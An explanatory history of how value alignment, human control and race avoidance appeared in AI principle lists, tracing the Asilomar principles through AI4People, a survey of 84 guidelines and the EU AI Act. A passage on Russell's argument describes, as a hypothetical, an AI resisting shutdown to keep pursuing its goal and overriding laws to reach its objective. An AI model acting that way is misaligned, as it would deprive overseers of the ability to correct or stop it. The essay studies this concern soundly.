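# Why "value alignment" appeared in some AI principle lists and vanished from others

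## What are AI principle lists, and which ideas does this history follow?

An AI principle list is a published, usually non-binding document that sets out how people should develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). Most lists have separate items, each with a heading such as "Safety" or "Transparency" and a sentence or two of explanation. Companies, professional bodies, expert groups, governments and international organisations have issued many such lists since 2016. A few headings appear in most of them. Some early lists also included value alignment (highly autonomous AI should have goals that stay in line with human values), human control over which decisions AI makes, and the avoidance of races between developers. Many later lists omitted these ideas or replaced them with narrower ones, and some of the ideas returned after 2022.

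### Who issues the lists, and for whom

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compares 27 lists of AI principles. It counts a text as a list if it covers the general governance of AI, proceeds item by item and states the issuer's values and attitudes. It excludes technical standards and the older principles for robotics. Of the 27 lists, 13 came from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations (a group in which the paper also places professional bodies), 10 from industry and 4 from governments.

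Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, included a wider range of documents, such as parliamentary reports and papers by data protection authorities. Of their 84 documents, private companies issued 19, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions 9, international bodies 8, and non-profits and professional associations 7 each. A political party issued one.

Some AI principle lists come from expert groups, which a government appoints but does not have to agree with. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), appointed in 2018, had 52 members from academia, civil society and industry. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) includes a notice that the text does not affect the members' own positions on specific points. A sentence in such a document may therefore be a compromise that few members would have written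 alone.

The audience varies as much as the issuer. In Jobin and colleagues' sample, 27 documents address several groups and 24 address the issuer's own members or staff. Ten are for the public sector, 5 for the private sector and 3 for developers or designers, while 13 name no audience. The audience affects how much a principle demands of the people who write it. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 sets out how OpenAI intends to act. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, calls on all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or operating a system.

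### Why a non-binding text can still matter

Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, surveyed documents from Europe, China, India, the United States and Australia and found almost none with the force of law. They reported a common worry about "ethics washing", in which principles are adopted for appearance while the practices they condemn continue. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) makes the stronger charge that companies discourage efforts to create binding rules by writing their own guidelines. That suspicion is reasonable for some company lists, but it fits less well with what happened to the AI HLEG's guidelines.

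The AI HLEG published its final guidelines in April 2019, with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Five years later, the European Union's AI Act entered into force. *Recital 27* of the Act recalls the seven principles, describes them as non-binding, and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct and voluntary standards. *From Bias to Accountability* (2025) also traces them into Articles 8 to 15, which impose duties on the makers of high-risk systems. "Human agency and oversight" corresponds to *Article 14*, which requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act binds private companies directly because it is an EU Regulation, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that it can also apply to providers outside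 the Union.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another. According to a law firm's alert, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the earlier date covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and the later one covers AI inside products such as medical devices. So even in the case where the link between a guideline and an enforceable duty is easiest to see, getting from one to the other will have taken more than eight years.

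Governments can also adopt one another's principles without making law. The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation in May 2019, and in June the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed principles drawn from it. Most OECD instruments do not bind members legally, but JD Supra's *AI Watch* describes the recommendations as a political commitment that governments should try to carry out. Definitions spread too, and the AI Act defines an "AI system" in nearly the same words as the OECD. In 2023, a California legislator proposed that the state endorse a non-profit's whole list. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) is the resolution, and it supports those principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a tracker of AI legislation, lists the resolution as enacted.

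Technical standards are another route. Daly and colleagues report in their survey that IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set up working groups to turn its ethical guidelines into standards. Procurement is also a possible route, since a public buyer can make a principle a condition of a contract, but there is less evidence for it. The survey also mentions a British project with the World Economic Forum to write guidelines for public purchases of AI, which had produced nothing by mid-2019.

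### The three ideas

The reference text for value alignment is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Principle 10 requires "highly autonomous" systems to be designed so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". For later comparisons, it matters that this principle covers a system's goals as well as its conduct, requires assurance as well as good intentions, and applies for as long as the system operates. Principle 11, "Human Values", is easily confused with it, but applies to any AI system and calls for compatibility with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. A credit-scoring program that treats applicants fairly could satisfy principle 11, but would hardly raise the problem that principle 10 addresses.

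Human control means that people decide whether and how to hand decisions to AI, and can take them back. Principle 16 states the first part: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It at most implies the second, but the choice to delegate would be worth little if people couldn't reverse it.

Human oversight is narrower than human control. It means that a person or procedure monitors, reviews or overrides a particular system in use. When San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, it exercised human control, whatever its reasons. Article 14 of the AI Act provides for human oversight instead. It takes the use of such systems as given and, with some exceptions, requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The two ideas overlap slightly, because Article 14 also requires that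 the overseer be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. But that power doesn't let the overseer decide whether the police should have bought the system, or whether a society should rely on thousands of them.

Race avoidance concerns the developer race, in which competition leads AI developers or states to cut corners on safety, as when two companies each skip a month of safety tests to release a model first. Principle 5 of the Asilomar list proposes cooperation between development teams as the remedy. A weapons race is competition between states to build lethal autonomous weapons, as when two states each order more self-targeting drones because the other has done so. States can take part in both races, so knowing who is competing is not enough to tell which race a drafter meant. The Asilomar list covers weapons separately in principle 18, under the heading "AI Arms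 Race". Someone who read only the headings could easily take it for a statement about AI competition in general.

### Four things that can happen to an idea

From one document to the next, drafters may keep an idea, even if they reword it. They may rename or narrow it, for example by replacing control over which decisions AI makes with oversight of individual systems. They may also move it somewhere it carries less weight, such as a footnote, annex or preamble, or they may drop it.

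The borders between these outcomes are partly a matter of judgement. A new name can leave an idea's reach unchanged or shrink it, and readers can tell which only from the full clause. An idea counts as "dropped" only if it appeared in an earlier draft, an earlier version by the same issuer, or a source that the drafters acknowledge. Zeng and colleagues found that the software company SAP's 2018 list may have missed artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks). Without an earlier SAP text that covered the topic, this counts only as an absence. They also caution that a gap in coverage may reflect a different emphasis and need not mean that the issuer never considered the matter.

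### Why a search for the phrase misleads

The experience of Zeng and colleagues suggests that simply searching each document for "value alignment" or "human control" would both miss relevant ideas and return irrelevant matches. They began with hand-picked keywords for ten topics, then used a language model trained on news text to find words of similar meaning. They cut off each list of candidates at the first word whose meaning had clearly strayed from the original. With the longer lists they found significantly more topics in the same documents, so the plain search had missed ideas expressed in other words.

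A keyword search can also find ideas that are not there. "Race" in the Asilomar list refers to competition, while in a list by UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, it appears beside gender and sexual orientation in a passage about bias. Zeng and colleagues noticed this ambiguity but put Asilomar's "race avoidance" and "arms race" together under "collaboration", which merges the race between developers with the race for weapons. "Control" is similarly ambiguous, appearing in their keywords as "human control" under safety and "control the data" under privacy.

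Drafters can keep the idea of control without using the word, or use the word and leave out part of the idea, and only a comparison of whole clauses can tell these cases apart. When the OECD revised its Recommendation in 2024, it called for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The clause does not contain the word "control", although it covers much of what taking a decision back would require. *Recital 27* explains human agency and oversight partly in terms of systems that humans can appropriately control and oversee. That passage uses the word, but it concerns how a system functions and does not address the prior choice of whether to delegate anything to it.

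### The main documents

The table gives the year each text first appeared. The Future of Life Institute dates its page August 2017, but the Asilomar principles go back to a conference in January of that year, as the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles* records. Some entries are not strictly principle lists, since the summit declarations are joint political statements and the AI Act and its amendment are law.

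| Year | Document | Issuer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tenets | Partnership on AI | Multi-stakeholder list |
| 2016 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | IEEE | Professional body's draft |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Non-profit list |
| 2017 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2 | IEEE | Professional body's draft |
| 2017 | Ethics & Society Principles | DeepMind | Company list |
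| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | AI developer's charter |
| 2018 | AI at Google: Our Principles | Google | Company list |
| 2018 | Microsoft AI Principles | Microsoft | Company list |
| 2018 | Principles for Trust and Transparency | IBM | Company list |
| 2018 | Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | AI HLEG | Expert group's draft |
| 2019 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition | IEEE | Professional body's guidelines |
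| 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | AI HLEG | Expert group's guidelines |
| 2019 | Recommendation on AI (revised 2023 and 2024) | OECD | Intergovernmental recommendation |
| 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research institute's list |
| 2019 | Governance Principles for the New Generation AI | Expert group of China's Ministry of Science and Technology | Government expert group's list |
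| 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | Intergovernmental list |
| 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology | Government expert group's list |
| 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Intergovernmental recommendation |
| 2023 | Hiroshima Process guiding principles | G7 | Intergovernmental list |
| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the AI summit in Britain | Summit declaration |
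| 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Governments at the AI summit in Seoul | Summit declaration |
| 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Binding law |
| 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Governments at the AI summit in Paris | Summit declaration |
| 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI | European Union | Binding law (amends the AI Act) |

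## How did value alignment enter the Asilomar principles?

"Value alignment" came into the Asilomar AI Principles from technical research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been writing since 2014 about how to build machines whose goals match what people want. The Future of Life Institute held a conference mainly about AGI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015, then funded researchers working on AI safety. In January 2017 it invited these researchers, company heads, and academics from other fields to a meeting in Asilomar, California, where they settled the list.

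### The phrase before 2017

The term "value alignment" predates the current debate about advanced AI. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) studied what it takes for a user to trust a technological agent whose values differ from the user's own. They treated this as a principal-agent problem, which economists study between employers and employees, with the added difficulty that the machine can perceive and do only a few things.

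The later sense is usually traced to Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge dated 14 November 2014. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, derives the now common "AI alignment" from the phrase "the value alignment problem" in that comment. It is unclear whether Russell invented the phrase. In another LessWrong discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one contributor remembers hearing that Russell named the problem, while another asked Russell at an event and was told he had not. The same discussion cites a 2014 paper by MIRI, a research non-profit, with "Aligning Superintelligence" in its title, so several people were probably using the word at about the same time.

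### Harm without malice

Russell's argument starts from the usual way of building AI, in which a person writes down an objective and the machine looks for the actions that score highest on it. In another essay for Edge, he pointed out that a machine can keep getting better at this while its decisions stay foolish, because nothing in the method checks the objective.

The trouble comes from what the objective leaves out. If a machine can affect n features of the world but its objective counts only k of them, it will often push the other n − k to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt its score and may slightly improve a feature that counts. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a blog post by someone who had just attended a workshop and conference on beneficial AI, uses the example of an assistant that fetches medicine from a pharmacy. If only speed counts,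 paying, standing in line and obeying traffic laws are just delays, so the assistant would steal the medicine without any malice toward the pharmacist.

Such mistakes are also hard to correct. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. When a weak system has a bad goal, someone notices and fixes it, but the same mistake might be permanent in a system that plans further ahead than its owners.

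The word "often" matters because the neglected features go to extremes only if the machine can find ways to trade them for gains on its objective, and a limited machine mostly can't. Russell conceded in the Edge essay that nobody yet understood how much the danger from small errors in alignment would grow as decision-making improved.

As a remedy, Russell wanted machines to learn the objective from people. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he described a domestic robot that sees its owner get up and make coffee, and infers that the owner values coffee in the morning. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a score that would explain the behaviour it observes. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the score and looks for the behaviour that maximises it.

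At Asilomar, Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) applied the idea to the off-switch. A machine that is certain of its objective can only lose if someone turns it off. A machine that is unsure what people want can learn from an attempt to turn it off, since the person is presumably doing so because something is going wrong. If people switch the machine off only when that serves their real objective, it is in the machine's interest to let them. Russell's slides present this as a theorem, but its condition is demanding, and the same slides describe humans as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. Still, the result shows how closely Russell linked alignment and control, since a machine aligned in this way accepts correction. The Asilomar list put them into separate principles, which made it easier for later drafters to keep one without the other.

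### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Wallach, Gomes and colleagues recall in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics* that a 2009 panel of the main American AI association reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired that panel, later told the Puerto Rico meeting that a majority of AI researchers now had some concern about superintelligence. He attributed the change to recent breakthroughs in computer perception and learning.

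The Puerto Rico conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 3 to 5 January 2015, according to a notice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). Besides the safety of AGI, the programme touched on job losses and United Nations talks about autonomous weapons. Wendell Wallach, who attended, was struck by how few guests came from machine ethics, a field that had spent more than a decade trying to build ethical considerations into machines' choices. Engineering ethics and the study of accidents in complex systems also had few representatives. Algorithmic bias and transparency, which later became standard in AI principle lists, received little or no attention. The people who would produce the Asilomar list therefore had alignment on their agenda before either of those subjects.

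According to Wallach and colleagues, many AI researchers were unhappy that work on AI safety had started because of speculation about AGI, which contributed to public fear of AI. They asked whether research on basic safety needed that speculation.

The conference led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Elon Musk also pledged $10 million to the Institute for AI safety research. Two years later, the Institute's grants helped determine who attended Asilomar. According to Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the programme began with a two-day workshop for grant recipients. The first session was about value learning, and its five speakers included Russell and Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM.

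The main conference followed on 5–8 January. Conn reports nearly 160 participants, and IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, reports 150. Russell, Rossi and Selman sat on the seven-member scientific organising committee with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the Institute's co-founder Max Tegmark. The guests included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI (which issued its Charter the next year) and Yann LeCun of Facebook. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker. Andrew Ng of Baidu was the only speaker listed under a Chinese organisation.

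The meeting's sponsors were Musk, Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and the Institute, the investor Alexander Tamas, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, and an academic research centre, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk, Tallinn and Tamas were also participants, so they could help settle the text of the principles, though this doesn't show that the sponsors dictated any of them.

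### How the organisers arrived at 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers drafted the principles. Before the conference, they read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additional principles, and the organisers revised the draft significantly.

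At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the revised list. They added several new principles, improved existing ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all attendees on each version. The final list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

The Institute's account omits the rejected versions and the vote on each principle, so it doesn't show whether value alignment passed easily or whether anyone proposed wording that would have covered more or fewer systems.

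The 90% threshold means that no principle was very divisive among the guests. Of the roughly 150 people there, at most 15 or so can have withheld support from any one principle. But the organisers had chosen the guests and written the first draft, and a number of the guests were working on value alignment, so the 90% can't be taken as an estimate of support among AI researchers in general, let alone the public. It also doesn't show that anyone supported the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90% support, the average guest would have withheld support from two or three of the 23, and which ones could have varied from guest to guest.

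A high threshold also probably favours wordings that people can support for different reasons. Comments the Future of Life Institute collected from signatories suggest this happened with value alignment. Anca Dragan, a colleague of Russell's at Berkeley, wanted machines to optimise "for the world we actually want". Rossi wanted a person who works with an AI system to be sure that its values are "aligned to that person". These aims differ, since what one user wants may be bad for everybody else.

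Rossi also thought principle 10 was too narrow. She wanted it to cover systems that work closely with people, including those where a human makes the final decision. In his slides, Russell likewise calls for value alignment in "subintelligent systems" that operate around people. Two of the organisers thus already favoured the wider use of the term found in later documents, so that use was not simply a misreading by outsiders.

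### What the principles ask for

The Asilomar list has three parts: "Research Issues" (principles 1 to 5), "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) and "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23). Value alignment (principle 10) and human control are both in the middle part, although principle 10 applies only to highly autonomous systems. A later drafter who wanted to avoid the topic of superintelligence could have deleted the last part and kept both ideas.

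Principle 10 does not specify whose values count, and Principle 2 lists the question of which values AI should align with among the topics that need research funding. The drafters were therefore asking developers to assure alignment with values that the list treats as unsettled.

Under Principle 16, people should choose whether to hand over decisions "to accomplish human-chosen objectives", so they also set the goals. A hospital that lets software rank its patients would satisfy this if it decided for itself what the ranking was for, but not if the software chose the goal.

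Principles 5 and 18 concern different races, the first between developers and the second between militaries. Under principle 5, developers should act, whereas principle 18 doesn't name anyone who should prevent a weapons race. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the list, said the weapons race was already under way and worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. A treaty against such weapons would not stop two laboratories from racing to AGI, and laboratories that cooperated on safety could still sell to armies. Readers do confuse the two races. AGORA's machine-generated summary of California's 2023 resolution on the principles refers to "avoiding an AI arms race" without mentioning the weapons.

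Among the longer-term principles, principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus. Principle 20 adds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and calls for planning and resources to match. Principle 21 requires that risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", be mitigated in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so even a small chance of human extinction would justify a large effort.

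Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI that improves or copies itself in ways that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. Principle 23 permits developers to build superintelligence, but only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all humanity.

Even signatories disagreed about this part. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted principle 19 as written but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied in effect that computer scientists often plan for the worst case, as in cryptography, and lose little if it never comes. Both signed the same sentence, so their signatures are little evidence of how much priority they wanted long-term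 risk to have.

### Objections to the text and to the guest list

Bill Hibbard, an AI safety researcher who had been a guest in Puerto Rico, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he objected that the list requires explanations only when AI causes harm or is involved in judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, because many of their effects would be too subtle for the public to notice. Without this disclosure, he argued, people would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret vague principles reasonably. He cited value alignment as one example, because people have conflicting interests and the list provides no way to balance them.

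Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help malicious developers. He answered that algorithms give only a short lead, and that a dangerous system also needs data and large resources, which others can detect. This underestimates how much harm someone who already has data and computers might do with a published method. But his wider case for transparency doesn't depend on this answer, because outsiders can hardly check whether a system is aligned if they don't know what it is for. He added that the organisers had not invited him or two colleagues who shared his view, and that any of them could have argued for a transparency principle at the conference.

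The blog post on Duck of Minerva questioned the concept of value alignment. When its author pressed people in AI about what "value-aligned" meant, they typically answered "the user's values", although Russell had written about the values of the human race. The author objected that a user's values are only preferences here, and that an assistant which serves them faithfully may violate other people's rights. Choosing whose preferences to include is also political, as the post illustrates with biased algorithms in criminal sentencing and hiring. One reader replied that real people's preferences, unlike those in simple economic models, usually include the well-being of others. That weakens the objection, but not for users who mean harm.

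Later critics focused on the procedure. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares the meeting with the 1975 conference at Asilomar, where about 140 participants, mostly molecular biologists, discussed how to safely resume experiments with recombinant DNA. Russell had cited the 1975 conference in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of slides, as proof that a research field can restrain itself, but Blue and Hogan draw the opposite lesson. Paul Berg, who led the 1975 effort, later warned that the model depends on scientists from publicly funded institutions and comes too late once corporations dominate research. People from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Apple took part in the 2017 meeting from the start.

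Some details of this critique are wrong. Blue and Hogan say over 1,000 people attended, and they count Meredith Whittaker among the absent critical scholars, although Conn's list includes both her and Kate Crawford, another critic of the AI industry. Their main objection still holds. The Future of Life Institute itself describes its conferences as "invite-only", and on its public discussion page it welcomed disagreement about principles that the participants had already chosen.

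### Signatures and a resolution in California

The organisers hoped that the list would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals", according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), published on 31 January, reports that the principles already had more than 1,500 signatures and that the centre's researchers had helped develop them. The total later reached 5,720, with 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others.

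The signatories included Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking and Jeff Dean of Google. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) cites endorsements by research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. They signed as individuals and did not commit their companies to anything.

The names still mattered to politicians. Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the list he was asking his colleagues to endorse. The California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), which endorsed the list, passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with 73 sponsors and no votes against it. The endorsement was not binding. Kiley said it would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, although the list warns developers against racing.

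The 2023 resolution was nearly identical. AGORA records it as enacted, but the California State Legislature's history of *ACR 96* (2023) shows only that the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 and the Senate then referred it to its judiciary committee. The Legislature's committee analysis suggests that lawmakers could read the longer-term principles lightly. It reproduces principle 21, which refers to existential risks, but then says the measure does not specifically address the existential threat that AI researchers had warned of that May. The resolution kept the full text of the principles, but its sponsor summed them up in the vocabulary of other lists, as "safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability". Fairness is not the heading of any Asilomar principle, and the summary omits value alignment and human control, which are both headings.

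### What the Institute came to think of voluntary principles

The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2017 that aspirational principles "alone are not enough" if nobody puts them into practice, and raised the question of government regulation. When it celebrated the California vote a year later, it acknowledged that the principles establish no enforceable policies.

The Future of Life Institute grew more impatient in its later statements. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, citing principle 20 and complaining that the planning that principle requires was not happening. The pause did not happen, and in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) the institute turned to lawmakers. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there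 is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support, conditions that principle 23 had not set. In February 2026 Tegmark said that safety and basic rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and urged lawmakers to write red lines into law.

The Future of Life Institute has nevertheless kept writing principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) contains 33 by the Institute's count, and its signatories are as far apart as Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon. It repeats the opening of Asilomar principle 16 almost word for word, then adds that humans should have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems. This makes explicit the power to take a decision back, which the Asilomar text at most implied. On race avoidance, Asilomar principle 5 called for development teams to cooperate on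 safety standards, whereas the declaration has an item headed "No Superintelligence Race".

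## What was lost when lists were merged and counted?

Many other lists soon followed the Asilomar list. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues had collected by April 2019, 88% had appeared after 2016. Some researchers merged several lists into one short list, and others counted how many documents contained each principle. Both groups had to decide which principles to treat as the same. Value alignment, race avoidance and the warnings about very advanced AI were mostly absorbed into broader headings or left out.

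### How six lists became five principles

The merger that mattered most for later policy came from Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*. AI4People was a European project with a scientific committee of 12 experts under Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. The committee took 47 principles from six sources:

- the Asilomar AI Principles
- the Montreal Declaration, from the University of Montreal
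- the general principles in version 2 of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body of the European Commission
- five principles in a report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI

Floridi and colleagues compared the 47 principles with four that are standard in medical ethics, because they thought bioethics resembles digital ethics more closely than any other field of applied ethics. The four are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (the patient's right to decide about treatment) and justice (mostly who gets scarce or new treatments).

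The four principles did not cover the demand, found in all six sources, that people should be able to understand how AI reaches decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Floridi and colleagues therefore added a fifth principle, "explicability", which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

The AI4People paper argues that its five principles capture the meaning of each of the 47 it merged. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five in its draft of December 2018, so the European guidelines started without anything the merger had lost.

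### Where the Asilomar ideas went

Human control was preserved best. Under autonomy, Floridi and colleagues quote Asilomar principle 16 and go further by proposing a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and can override any delegation later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. One of the project's 20 recommendations calls for an assessment, with public participation, of which tasks society should not delegate to AI at all.

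The article even describes a kind of loss of control, in which people hand over one function after another, lose the ability to monitor the systems, and find that harms have accumulated and become entrenched. This doesn't require superintelligence, which may be why it was easy to include in a text about AI in everyday use.

Value alignment did worse, since the discussion of the five principles never mentions Asilomar principle 10. The word "alignment" appears in the recommendation on delegation, which calls for "alignment with societal values", but this means that the public decision about what to delegate should match those values, not that an AI system's goals should.

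Non-maleficence covers only part of value alignment. Floridi and colleagues include harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines" under it, but that is the bad result, whereas principle 10 requires designers to assure beforehand that the system has the right goals. A developer who reads only "do no harm" wouldn't learn about that duty.

The medical model probably made the gap harder to see. Medical ethics gives duties to doctors and rights to patients, and has little need for a principle about the goals of a drug or a scalpel. Floridi and colleagues came close to the problem when they asked whether to guard against "Frankenstein or his monster", meaning the developers or the technology. They saw no need to choose, because the point is to prevent harm from either. But the distinction matters for value alignment, since a well-meaning developer can still build a system with the wrong goals.

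The authors probably did not all dislike the idea, since one of them, Francesca Rossi, had wanted principle 10 to cover more systems.

"Capability caution" changed meaning between the Asilomar principles and Floridi and colleagues' synthesis. Asilomar principle 19 advises forecasters not to assume that AI will stop at some limit. Floridi and colleagues put the phrase in the heading of their section on non-maleficence and describe it as a need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". In a passage about misuse, this sounds like a warning to handle powerful systems carefully. A policymaker who had read only the synthesis would hardly guess that the original was advice about forecasting.

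Something similar happened to principle 23, which is about superintelligence and is headed "Common Good". Under beneficence, Floridi and colleagues note that Asilomar and the House of Lords committee both use the phrase "common good". But the Lords were writing about AI in general, and pairing the two made Asilomar's condition on building superintelligence look like a general wish that AI should do good. The section mentions self-improving AI as a threat but doesn't cover the catastrophic and existential risks in principle 21.

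The only race mentioned in the synthesis is the "AI arms race", which in the Asilomar list means the weapons race of principle 18. Principle 5, on the race between AI developers, is absent. Floridi and colleagues may have excluded it from the 47 principles because the Asilomar list puts it under "Research Issues" and they wanted principles for the adoption of AI in society. Since they acknowledge the Asilomar list as a source, both value alignment and race avoidance count here as dropped, not merely absent.

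Another pair of researchers might have sorted the same texts differently. Floridi and colleagues found autonomy explicitly stated in four of the six sources, not including IEEE's. Yet Zeng and colleagues quote IEEE's general principles as requiring that AI "always be subordinate to human judgment and control", which is at least as strong as some of the statements Floridi and colleagues counted.

### Counting 84 documents

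Jobin, Ienca and Vayena wanted to know whether the many AI guidelines were converging. (Effy Vayena also co-wrote AI4People.) There is no database of AI guidelines, so they searched in stages. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links to guidelines, 28 more through Google searches, and another 17 in the references of those documents. They kept watching for new texts until 23 April 2019 and added 12. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

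Next, one researcher read every document and attached a short label, or code, to each relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the codes into eleven categories, with help from the literature on ethics.

Transparency, the most common principle, appears in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appears in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, beneficence in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, and trust in 28. The least common are sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

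None of the eleven categories is about alignment. The article mentions aligning AI with human values once, as one of several strategies for doing good, citing IEEE and the government of Dubai but not the Asilomar list. "Control" and "oversight" are also absent from the codes that define the categories. Jobin and colleagues treat oversight as a means to other ends, such as transparency or the prevention of harm.

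### Four Asilomar principles in eleven categories

We can see what merging does to a list by matching the four Asilomar principles on race avoidance, value alignment, human control and large-scale risk with Jobin and colleagues' closest codes.

| Asilomar principle | Closest code | Category | Documents in category | What the total doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Safety | Non-maleficence | 60 | That competition leads developers to cut corners |
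| 10, Value Alignment | None; "benefits" is a loose fit | Beneficence | 41 | The goals of the system, and the duty to assure them |
| 16, Human Control | Choice | Freedom and autonomy | 34 | The decision whether to delegate to AI at all |
| 21, Risks | Harm, prevention | Non-maleficence | 60 | The size of the harm, up to human extinction |

Principle 10 is the hardest to place. The article mentions alignment under beneficence, but a coder could also argue for non-maleficence because alignment prevents accidents. Principle 16 is easier to place because it says that humans should "choose". But the 34 documents in its category also include texts about freedom of expression, consent to data collection and the freedom to use a preferred platform, so a reader cannot tell from the count how many would let people refuse to hand a decision to AI.

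Asilomar principles 5 and 21 both fall under non-maleficence, where Jobin and colleagues found that harm mostly means discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. They cite the Asilomar list there for cooperation "across disciplines and stakeholders" and for mitigating risks. If they had principle 5 in mind, their summary omits that the parties who should cooperate are rivals.

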